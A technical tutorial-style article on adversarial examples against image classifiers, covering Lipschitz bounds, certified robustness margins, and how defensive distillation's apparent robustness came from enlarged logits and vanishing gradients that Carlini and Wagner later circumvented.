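# Smooth and Lipschitz-constrained neural networks as defences against adversarial examples

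## Adversarial examples, Lipschitz constants and margins

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, to make a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and changed the pixel values too slightly for a person to notice. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their published sample an ostrich. They also compared tailored changes with random noise on handwritten digits. The tailored changes reduced accuracy to zero, while noise about sixteen times as large left about half the digits correctly classified, even though it made them hardly readable.

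If tiny changes in the input cause large changes in the output, an obvious remedy is to train networks whose output changes slowly. Researchers have tried this for more than a decade. Some soften the training labels or penalise steep gradients, while others build networks with a proven upper bound on how fast the output can change. Whether a method works depends a good deal on which quantity it makes small.

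### Classifiers, losses and distances

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each pixel (three for each pixel in a colour image), usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It returns one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, written $Z_1, \dots, Z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the prediction is the class with the largest one. The margin is the top logit minus the runner-up. A final step, the softmax, turns logits into probabilities:

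$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{e^{Z_1} + \dots + e^{Z_K}}.$$

The softmax never changes which class ranks first, but it matters for training because the usual objective, the cross-entropy loss, is computed from its output. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the correct class $y$. It is near zero when $p_y$ is near 1 and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

An attacker holds the network's weights fixed and computes the input gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Backpropagation finds this gradient efficiently, as it does for the gradient with respect to the weights during training.

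*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three norms that the field mostly uses to measure how much an adversarial example differs from the original image. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. In a 28-by-28 grey image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, switching one pixel from black (0) to white (1) has size 1 in all three norms. Brightening all 784 pixels by 0.1 has size 784 in L0, 2.8 in L2 and only 0.1 in L-infinity. A defence can therefore look strong in one norm and weak in another, and a robustness figure means little without its norm and perturbation size, epsilon. Carlini and Wagner add that none of the three norms matches human perception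 perfectly.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Hiding the network gives limited protection, because adversarial examples built against one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. When they built adversarial examples against one network and scaled up the perturbations slightly, the other network had an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. A black-box attacker can therefore train a substitute network, build adversarial examples against it, and use them on the target, which is why Carlini and Wagner treat white-box access as a realistic assumption.

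### Attacks and adversarial training

The simplest attack rests on a piece of arithmetic about linear functions. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, and an attacker shifts every input by epsilon in whichever direction raises the score. The score rises by epsilon times the average weight size times the number of inputs. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. With an average weight of 0.05, moving each value by 0.01 shifts the score by about 1.5. No single change is noticeable, and the sum is large. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are linear enough for the same trick to work on them, and turned it into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

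$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{loss}).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" introduced the fast gradient sign method, which perturbs an image in one step using a single gradient. With epsilon at 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves the image to the nearest point within the permitted distance of the original, then recomputes the gradient. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Because the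 conjecture covers only such attacks, it gives no assurance that a network with uninformative gradients is robust.

Carlini and Wagner changed the target of the search. Their attack looks for the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the network choose a class $t$ of the attacker's choosing, by minimising

$$\|\delta\| + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

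The second term is the best rival logit minus the target logit. It stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$, which sets how confident the mistake should be. The L2 attack squares the length of the change. The constant $c$ balances a small change against a successful one, and a search finds the smallest $c$ that works. Using logits instead of probabilities is important. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives, and the cross-entropy loss, which earlier work had favoured, did worst. They attributed this to the softmax. Its output is so flat around a clean image that the average gradient was about one millionth, compared with about one half at the nearest adversarial example, and no single value of $c$ works in both places. The logits change almost linearly along the same path.

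Adversarial training turns these attacks into a defence. The network trains on adversarial examples generated against itself as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM examples into training and cut the error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a nested problem,

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

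where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $S$ for the permitted changes, and used PGD for the inner maximum. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on provably smooth networks, put the current best at 74%, from a network that learned from 300 million synthetic images. Both figures are measurements against known attacks. PGD finds a bad perturbation without any assurance that it is the worst one, so adversarial training comes with no proof.

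### The Lipschitz constant of a network

A proof needs a statement about every possible perturbation at once, and the Lipschitz constant provides one. For a function $f$ it is the smallest number $L$ such that, for any two inputs,

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, loosely describe the Lipschitz constant $L$ as a bound on the slope, meaning that if the input moves by epsilon, the output moves by at most $L$ times epsilon. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, explain that for a differentiable function with a single output, $L$ in the L2 norm is exactly the largest gradient length anywhere in the domain. The gradient at a single image describes the function only near that image, and its length can be less than $L$.

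The Lipschitz constant of a single layer is often easy to find. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so the constant depends only on $W$. For Euclidean length, it is the largest singular value of $W$, or spectral norm, which is the most that $W$ can stretch any vector. The ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is the most common non-linear step in image networks, never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1. Luo and colleagues proved that the softmax has constant one half, correcting the value of 1 given in part of the literature.

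Layers form a chain, and their constants multiply. If $g$ comes first with constant $L_g$ and $f$ follows with constant $L_f$, then

$$\|f(g(x)) - f(g(x'))\| \le L_f\,\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L_f L_g\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Repeating the step for every layer shows that a network's Lipschitz constant is no larger than the product of its layers' constants. Szegedy and colleagues noted this in the paper that introduced adversarial examples in deep networks. They computed bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4 for the eight AlexNet layers that have weights. Each bound is modest, but their product is about 790,000, excluding any contribution from the normalisation layers.

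That number does not by itself explain adversarial examples. As Szegedy and colleagues noted, a small bound guarantees that none exist within some distance, but a large bound does not show that any do. The product can also exceed the true Lipschitz constant by an enormous factor. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) derives a bound of 2,510 for a version of AlexNet and about 9.7 trillion for GoogLeNet, a deeper network. The largest ratios of output change to input change found among sampled inputs were 0.007 and 0.048, respectively. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on the large ImageNet photograph collection, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) reports an upper bound some 40 orders of magnitude above the lower one. Sampling can miss the inputs where the output changes fastest, so the true constant lies somewhere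 between the sampled ratio and the upper bound, but probably not near the upper bound.

The absolute value function $|x|$ shows why multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants can overestimate the constant of the whole network. The function has Lipschitz constant 1. A network can compute it by copying $x$ into $x$ and $-x$, applying a ReLU to each, and adding the results. Huster and colleagues point out that in the L-infinity norm the first layer has constant 1 and the second has constant 2, because adding two numbers can double a change that both of them share. The product is therefore 2. But $x$ and $-x$ are never both positive, so at most one ReLU is active at a time and the doubling never happens. Each factor in the product assumes the worst possible input to its own layer, which the previous layer may never produce. With fifty layers, these overestimates compound. *Pay attention to your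 loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard, which in practice rules it out for large networks.

### From a margin to a certified radius

An upper bound on $L$ turns the margin into a robustness guarantee. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a short proof of the L2 version for networks with many outputs.

Let $y$ be the predicted class and $m$ its margin, and let $L$ bound the Lipschitz constant of the map from image to logits. An attacker adds a change $\delta$, and logit $i$ moves by some amount $a_i$. The Lipschitz condition limits the Euclidean length of the whole list of movements to $L\|\delta\|_2$. For some other class $j$ to catch up with $y$, the difference $a_j - a_y$ has to reach at least $m$. But

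$$a_j - a_y \ \le\ |a_j| + |a_y| \ \le\ \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{a_j^2 + a_y^2} \ \le\ \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

The middle step holds because two numbers with a fixed sum of squares have the largest sum when they are equal. So the worst case is an even split, in which the top logit falls and one rival rises by the same amount, and this is where the $\sqrt{2}$ comes from. No class can overtake $y$ as long as

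$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. A margin of 0.5 with $L = 1$ gives $0.5/1.414 = 0.354$. Tests on CIFAR-10 commonly use an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, which a network with $L = 1$ can certify with a margin of about 0.2. This modest radius allows a single colour value to move by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values to move by about two thirds of a step each. The same reasoning in the L-infinity norm gives a factor of 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, because both logits can move by the full amount at once.

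Once $L$ is known, certifying a prediction takes one ordinary run of the network, because the margin can be computed from the output. The certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. Brau and colleagues stress that a misclassified image can also have a valid certificate, so certified accuracy counts only the test images that are both correctly classified and certified at the chosen epsilon.

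Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much a loose $L$ shrinks the certified radius of a small, ordinarily trained network. The median radius they could certify was 0.012, while an attack needed a median change of 0.97, about 80 times as much. Roughly a factor of 40 came from the layer-by-layer bound exceeding the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Using one constant for the whole input space instead of a local one added a factor of only about 1.13. The remaining factor of 1.8 was the gap between the radius implied by the local constant and the attack's result. These factors are estimates, because they approximated the true constants by the largest gradients they could find, but the layer-by-layer bound is clearly the main source of the gap.

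### Rescaling the logits

Now multiply every logit by 100. The final layer can do this by itself, with weights and biases a hundred times larger. The order of the classes is the same for every possible image, so every prediction is the same and the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches, has not moved at all. The margin and the Lipschitz constant both grow a hundredfold, and their ratio stays put. For a classifier with two classes and the numbers used above:

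| | Original logits | Logits times 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.5 | 50 |
| Lipschitz constant | 1 | 100 |
| Certified L2 radius | 0.354 | 0.354 |
| Probability of the top class | 0.62 | 1 minus 2 × 10⁻²² |
| Size of the loss gradient, relative to the original | 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |

A small Lipschitz constant or a large margin is meaningful only in relation to the other, because rescaling a network's logits changes both. Béthune and colleagues point out that dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy and the same vulnerability to attack. For example, an AlexNet with its logits divided by 790,000 would satisfy the strictest smoothness requirement in the literature, but its margins would be tiny, and the same faint changes to photographs would still make it classify them as ostriches.

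A network with a large margin can still be vulnerable to small perturbations. Brau and colleagues compared a standard 56-layer network with a 1-Lipschitz one on a CIFAR-10 image. The standard network had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, for which the formula requires a margin of only 0.34.

This becomes a practical problem in the last two rows of the table. Rescaling the logits changes the cross-entropy loss but not the decision boundary. Once the network classifies an image correctly, it can lower the loss further by enlarging its logits, which also flattens the loss around that image. An attacker who relies on the gradient of the loss then has almost no gradient to follow, even though the nearest adversarial example is no farther away. Carlini and Wagner found in *Defensive Distillation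 is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) that defensive distillation, an early and well-known defence, stopped existing attacks by enlarging the inputs to the softmax in this way. Scale can also undermine a penalty on the Lipschitz constant, because the network can reduce the penalty by shrinking its logits. If the margins shrink in proportion, the network is no more robust than before. A defence therefore has to increase the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant.

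### Flat almost everywhere

Rescaling a classifier changes its slope but not its boundary. A step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, but its boundary can still be close to an input. Suppose a classifier with one input returns −1 below 0.501 and +1 above it. At the input 0.5 its gradient is zero, so it would pass any test of smoothness based on gradients there, even though the boundary is only 0.001 away.

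Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network. The function rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. Ordinary image files already store pixels at those levels, so the staircase leaves them unchanged, and an adversarial example saved as an ordinary image still fools the network. But the gradient with respect to the input is now zero at almost every point. This is an example of gradient masking, in which the gradients no longer help an attacker even though adversarial examples are still close by.

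Goodfellow was criticising CLEVER, a robustness score that estimates the local Lipschitz constant from gradients sampled at random points around an image. On the staircase, every sampled gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates the network as highly robust. A staircase has jumps and therefore no finite Lipschitz constant, which puts it outside CLEVER's stated scope. Goodfellow met this objection by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then has a finite constant, and narrowing the ramps makes a random sample less likely to land on one. A ramp that takes up a hundredth of a step must be a hundred times as steep as one spanning the whole step, so the true constant grows while the sampled gradients go to zero. The same problem can arise without a deliberate staircase, because computers store numbers to limited precision and can round the very small gradient of a saturated unit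 to zero.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) offers a partial reply. CLEVER uses the logits rather than the softmax output, which avoids the vanishing gradient in the table above, because the gradient of the logits grows a hundredfold there. CLEVER also samples many points, so it should reach beyond a small flat patch around the image. Neither defence helps against the staircase, where the flatness extends over the whole input space, and the paper leaves non-differentiable layers such as pixel rounding as a remaining concern. More generally, the largest gradient in a sample can fall below the true maximum but never exceed it, while the certificate requires an $L$ at least as large as that maximum.

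## Defensive distillation: the method and the first results

Defensive distillation is meant to make a classifier smoother by changing its training labels and the softmax used in training. The architecture stays the same, and training needs no adversarial examples. The method adapts a technique for shrinking networks.

### Soft labels and temperature

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace a large network, or a group of networks whose predictions are averaged, with a small one that takes less computation to run. They trained the small network on the large one's output probabilities. An ordinary, or hard, label gives probability 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. The large network's probabilities form a soft label, which also shows which mistakes are plausible. For example, a network may have only a tiny chance of mistaking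 a photograph of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still much more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

These small probabilities are informative, but often too small to affect training. A handwritten 2 might have probability $10^{-6}$ of being a 3 and $10^{-9}$ of being a 7, while for another 2 the numbers are the other way round. The cross-entropy loss hardly registers the difference. Hinton and colleagues therefore divided the logits by a number $T$, the softmax temperature:

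$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_l e^{Z_l/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax. As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach one another, and as $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the top class approaches 1. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only classes in the example, a temperature of 20 would turn the probabilities into about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19, which a small network can easily learn from. The small network is trained at the same high temperature and then run at temperature 1.

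On MNIST, the large network made 67 errors on the test digits and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels at $T = 20$, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After they corrected the smaller network's bias against the missing class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had never trained on one. Soft labels can clearly carry a lot of information about how classes resemble each other.

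### The defence

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, kept the soft labels and dropped the compression. Their procedure, which they published at a security conference in 2016, has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the hard labels with the softmax at a high temperature $T$.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature $T$, and replace the image's label with the resulting probabilities.
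3. Train a new network of the same shape, the distilled network, on these soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature to 1 and use the distilled network to classify new images.

The defence requires one extra training run and adds no computation at test time. Papernot and colleagues wanted a method that barely changed the network's architecture, accuracy or speed. They rejected direct penalties on the network's derivatives because they thought these would make training worse and constrain the network only very near the training images.

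### Why it was supposed to work

With a hard label, the cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct class, so training pushes every other probability towards zero, whatever the image looks like. Papernot and colleagues considered this a source of overconfidence. A badly written 7 may look a lot like a 1, and a soft label of 0.6 for 7 and 0.4 for 1 records this similarity. They expected a distilled network that learns such similarities to fit the training images less tightly and behave more consistently around them.

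Their main argument about smoothness uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Its entry for class $i$ and pixel value $x_j$ is the rate at which $p_i$ changes as $x_j$ changes. Write $g = \sum_l e^{Z_l/T}$, so that $p_i = e^{Z_i/T}/g$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_j} e^{Z_i/T} = \frac{1}{T}\, e^{Z_i/T}\, \frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j}.$$

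The factor $1/T$ comes from the division inside the exponent. Each term of $g$ produces the same factor when differentiated, so it moves to the front when the quotient rule combines them:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{p_i}{T}\Big(\frac{\partial Z_i}{\partial x_j} - \sum_l p_l\,\frac{\partial Z_l}{\partial x_j}\Big).$$

Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian. This is too strong, because the probabilities in the formula also depend on $T$. With two classes, the top probability $p$ changes with the margin at a rate of $p(1-p)/T$. At a margin of 0.5, raising $T$ from 1 to 20 cuts this rate from 0.235 to 0.0125. But at a margin of 20, the same change raises it from about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.0098, because the softmax at temperature 1 is almost flat at that margin.

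Step 4 has a further problem, because the factor $1/T$ disappears when $T$ returns to 1. Papernot and colleagues believed that the lower sensitivity would remain because the weights were learned at the high temperature and do not change afterwards, but they added that "further formal analysis is needed". Changing the temperature of a trained network only rescales its logits, so it cannot move the decision boundary. Adversarial examples would be farther from the original inputs only if training put the boundary somewhere else, and the derivation gives no reason to expect that.

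Papernot and colleagues also drew on learning theory. A learning rule is stable if swapping one training example barely changes the trained model's loss on any example, and this change shrinks to zero as the training set grows. According to a 2010 theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, if a stable rule's training loss also approaches the lowest possible value, its expected loss on new data approaches the best achievable. Papernot and colleagues argued that, at a suitable temperature, two training sets that differ in one item produce almost the same soft labels, and that distillation is therefore stable. They acknowledged that they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one.

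Even a complete proof would not have shown that distillation protects against adversarial examples. At very high temperatures all soft labels approach equal probabilities, so they agree across training sets whether or not the networks have learned anything useful. Generalisation also concerns new images from the same source as the training data, rather than inputs that an attacker chooses deliberately. Papernot and colleagues noted that adversarial examples need not come from the distribution that the network is trained to model.

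Ideal training would make the distilled network reproduce the teacher. The distilled network's cross-entropy loss on an image is the entropy of the teacher's soft label plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distilled network's probabilities are from the teacher's. Only the divergence depends on the distilled network, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Papernot and colleagues attributed the better behaviour they saw in practice to imperfect optimisation and a finite training set, which would mean that training a second network helps because it does not copy the first one exactly.

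### The saliency-map attack

To test the defence, they used an attack that most of the same researchers had developed. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed it to change few pixels by a large amount, so it keeps the L0 norm small. The attacker picks a wrong class as the target and computes the Jacobian at the current image. For every pair of pixels, the attacker then adds up two quantities:

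- $\alpha$, the rate at which the target's score rises as the two pixels get brighter;
- $\beta$, the rate at which the scores of all other classes, taken together, rise.

A useful pair has positive $\alpha$ and negative $\beta$. The attacker chooses the pair with the largest $-\alpha\beta$, sets both pixels to the maximum value, removes them from the search and recomputes the Jacobian. The attacker repeats these steps until the network predicts the target class or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit.

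Pairs work better than single pixels because one pixel can make up for the other's flaw. Suppose one pixel has rates of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other classes, and another has rates of −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, since the first raises the other classes slightly and the second lowers the target. Together they have $\alpha = 4.5$ and $\beta = -5.9$, which makes them a good choice.

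Against an undefended digit classifier, the attack reached its target in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts. It could change up to 112 of the 784 pixels (14.29%), and successful attempts changed 4.02% on average, or about 32 pixels. Paid online participants correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of digits with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of digits with more than that changed.

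In this original attack, Papernot and colleagues computed the derivatives from the logits because they had found that the softmax produces extreme derivatives, which made the choice of pixels less accurate. But when they attacked distilled networks, they used the softmax probabilities, as they later confirmed to Carlini and Wagner.

### Attack success at different temperatures

Papernot and colleagues trained one network for MNIST and a wider one for CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional layers, two pooling layers, two fully connected layers and a softmax. Without distillation, the networks correctly classified 99.51% of the MNIST test images and 80.95% of the CIFAR-10 ones. The researchers took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each image to each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 900 attempts per network. An attempt failed if it required changing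 more than 112 features, where a feature is one pixel in MNIST and one colour value in CIFAR-10. They repeated the experiment on networks distilled at different temperatures, always running the finished network at temperature 1.

| Training temperature | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 87.89% | 95.89% |
| 1 | 92.78% | 91% |
| 2 | 87.67% | 82.23% |
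| 5 | 67% | 24.67% |
| 10 | 47.56% | 6.78% |
| 20 | 18.23% | 1.34% |
| 40 | 9.34% | 0.45% |
| 100 | 5.11% | 0.45% |

At $T = 100$, four of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded, and 46 on CIFAR-10. (The paper is inconsistent about some CIFAR-10 figures, and also gives 16.76% for $T = 20$.) Distillation had little effect on accuracy. The MNIST network lost less than 1.28 percentage points at every temperature tested, and the CIFAR-10 network lost at most 1.37. At $T = 20$ the CIFAR-10 network improved slightly, to 81.39%.

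The row for $T = 1$ isolates the effect of the soft labels, because the distilled network still learns from the teacher's probabilities but at the ordinary temperature. Attack success barely fell on MNIST and rose on CIFAR-10, and the large improvement came only with higher temperatures. Papernot and colleagues attributed much of the benefit to the information that soft labels carry about similarities between classes, partly because ordinary label smoothing, which lacks that information, had left attack success at 86%. But on MNIST, distillation at $T = 1$ did no better than label smoothing.

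More recently, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, tested temperature without distillation. They trained a 50-layer network on the hard labels of CIFAR-10 at various temperatures and evaluated it at temperature 1. Under an untargeted PGD attack that could change each value by up to 8/255, accuracy was zero after training at $T = 1$ and 94.29% after training at $T = 100$. The second figure should arouse suspicion, because it is far above the 74% of the best adversarially trained network. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack with the same limit, the $T = 100$ network's accuracy was only 37.32%, and Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent robustness does not extend to targeted attacks. High-temperature training can evidently defeat a standard attack without soft labels or a second network, but adversarial examples remain easy to find.

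Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, extended the original tests to the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with epsilon at 0.3, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of test images against the ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at $T = 100$. The fast gradient sign method uses a different norm from the original attack, but it also relies on gradients computed through the softmax.

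### Gradients and the robustness score

Papernot and colleagues also directly measured the derivatives that an attacker would use, averaging their size for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Without distillation, this average was above 0.001 for 4,763 images and below $10^{-40}$ for only 8. After distillation at $T = 100$, it was above 0.001 for 172 images and below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908. They described this as a reduction by factors of more than $10^{30}$ and took it as evidence that the network had become smoother around the data.

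Their derivation does not explain the size of the reduction. A factor of $1/T$ would account for only a hundredfold decrease at $T = 100$, and that factor is absent when the network runs at temperature 1. The flattening of the softmax at very large margins can easily produce a reduction this large. The computations also used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$ and become zero below about $10^{-45}$. For most images, the attack therefore had to choose pixels using derivatives that were either zero or close to the smallest values the computer could represent.

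Their robustness score was meant to measure distance instead of slope. Ideally, it would be the average, over all natural images, of the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. Since nobody can search every possible change, they approximated it with the saliency-map attack. They ran the attack on each of the 10,000 test images towards all nine wrong classes, took the smallest number of changed features for each image, and averaged these minimums as a percentage of all features. On MNIST the score rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at $T = 20$, an increase of 790%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at $T = 50$, an increase of 556%.

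A score of this kind depends on the attack used, because a successful attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a failed attack gives no bound. The MNIST score of 13.79% corresponds to 108 pixels, just below the 112-pixel limit. In the earlier experiment at the same temperature, only 12 of 900 attempts succeeded, so at least 88 of the 100 images had no successful attack. If the same limit applied here, the score mostly reflects where the search stopped, and the true distances could be much smaller.

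### "Does not start an arms race"

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work and called for tests against them. But they wrote that defensive distillation "does not start an arms race between defenders and attackers". They reasoned that existing attacks were already approximately optimal for any network, so an attacker who knew about the defence would have no clear way to exploit that knowledge.

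Carlini and Wagner showed within a year that this was wrong. They adapted the saliency-map attack to distilled networks by undoing the effect of the enlarged logits. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and attributed part of its apparent success to gradient masking.

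## How defensive distillation was broken

Most of the apparent strength of defensive distillation is a side effect of training at a high temperature $T$ and then switching to temperature 1, which leaves the logits about $T$ times too large for the softmax.

### Larger logits and vanishing gradients

During training, the loss depends on the logits $Z$ only through $Z/T$. A network needs logits a hundred times larger to produce the same probabilities at $T = 100$ as at $T = 1$, and training enlarges them. Carlini and Wagner measured this growth on MNIST by summing the absolute values of each image's ten logits (the L1 norm). The average was 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it at $T = 100$, an 83-fold increase.

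Suppose an ordinary network with three classes gives an image the logits (4, 1, 0), and the first class is correct. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class. Here the gradient is (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017), and backpropagation uses it to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels.

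If distillation multiplies the logits by 100, they become (400, 100, 0). The runner-up's probability is now about $e^{-300}$, or $5 \times 10^{-131}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number, so the computer stores the probabilities as exactly 1, 0 and 0. The gradient is then zero for all three logits, and therefore for every pixel, so FGSM returns the image unchanged. This rounding happens once the margin exceeds about 104, so a hundredfold increase makes the gradient zero for any image whose margin would otherwise have been above about 1.04.

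An attacker who has the weights can divide the logits by 100 before the softmax, which returns them to (4, 1, 0) and restores the gradient. The division leaves every decision unchanged, so any adversarial example that fools the rescaled network also fools the distilled one. Logit growth probably also explains the suspiciously high accuracy under PGD that Xuan and colleagues measured without distillation, since their network went through the same temperature change.

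### The modified saliency-map attack

Carlini and Wagner published the first attack of this kind in July 2016. They started from the saliency-map attack and computed its derivatives from the softmax output after dividing the logits by $T$. They also chose one pixel at a time instead of a pair, which cut the search's computation by a factor of several hundred, and replaced the product $-\alpha\beta$ with the difference $\alpha - \beta$. The last change has little effect because softmax probabilities sum to 1, so the other classes lose whatever the target class gains, and $\beta$ equals $-\alpha$. Both rules therefore pick the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest.

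Carlini and Wagner's modified attack made an MNIST network distilled at $T = 100$ output a chosen wrong class in 96.4% of attempts, changing 36.4 pixels on average. The original attack had succeeded in 0.45% of attempts with the same limit of 112 pixels. They confirmed that the modified attack also worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100.

Against an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average, so the defended network was the easier target. Carlini and Wagner noted that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks. The comparison still shows that distillation had not made adversarial examples rare.

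### Distances in three norms

Their longer paper, presented at a security conference in 2017, measured how far adversarial examples are from the original inputs. Multiplying all logits by 100 also multiplies the logit difference in their L2 attack by 100, and the search offsets this by choosing a constant $c$ that is 100 times smaller. Changing only the scale of a network's logits therefore doesn't make it more resistant to the attack.

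Carlini and Wagner built attacks for the other two norms around the same logit difference:

- **L0:** Every pixel is open to change at first. The attacker runs the L2 attack, estimates each pixel's contribution by multiplying its change by its gradient, and freezes the pixel that contributed least. This repeats until the L2 attack fails on the pixels that remain.
- **L-infinity:** Minimising the largest change directly works badly, because the penalty acts on only one pixel at a time and the search swings between two nearly equal ones. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, which starts at 1 and drops by a tenth whenever all the changes fit below it.

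They copied the original architectures and training settings, distilled at $T = 100$, and attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. All three attacks succeeded on every image, even when the results were rounded to pixel values that an ordinary image file can store. The earlier attacks found no adversarial examples on the same distilled networks. The table gives the mean distance to an adversarial example when the attacker targets a wrong class chosen at random.

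| Norm and dataset | Ordinary network | Distilled network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 16 pixels | 19 pixels | 19% |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 15 pixels | 15% |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added almost no value. That fits the MNIST results but understates the change on CIFAR-10, where two of the distances rose by about four fifths. The decision boundary may have moved a little, or the attack may have worked slightly less well on the distilled network, since each distance is only an upper bound on the true minimum. Either way, the protection is small in absolute terms. A largest change of 0.023 is about 6 of the 255 steps in a colour value, and tests on CIFAR-10 commonly allow an attacker 8.

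They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. When they repeated the saliency-map attack, its success fell quickly as the temperature rose, just as in the original experiments. But with the L2 attack, the mean distance to adversarial examples had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05), so raising the temperature had not pushed them any farther away.

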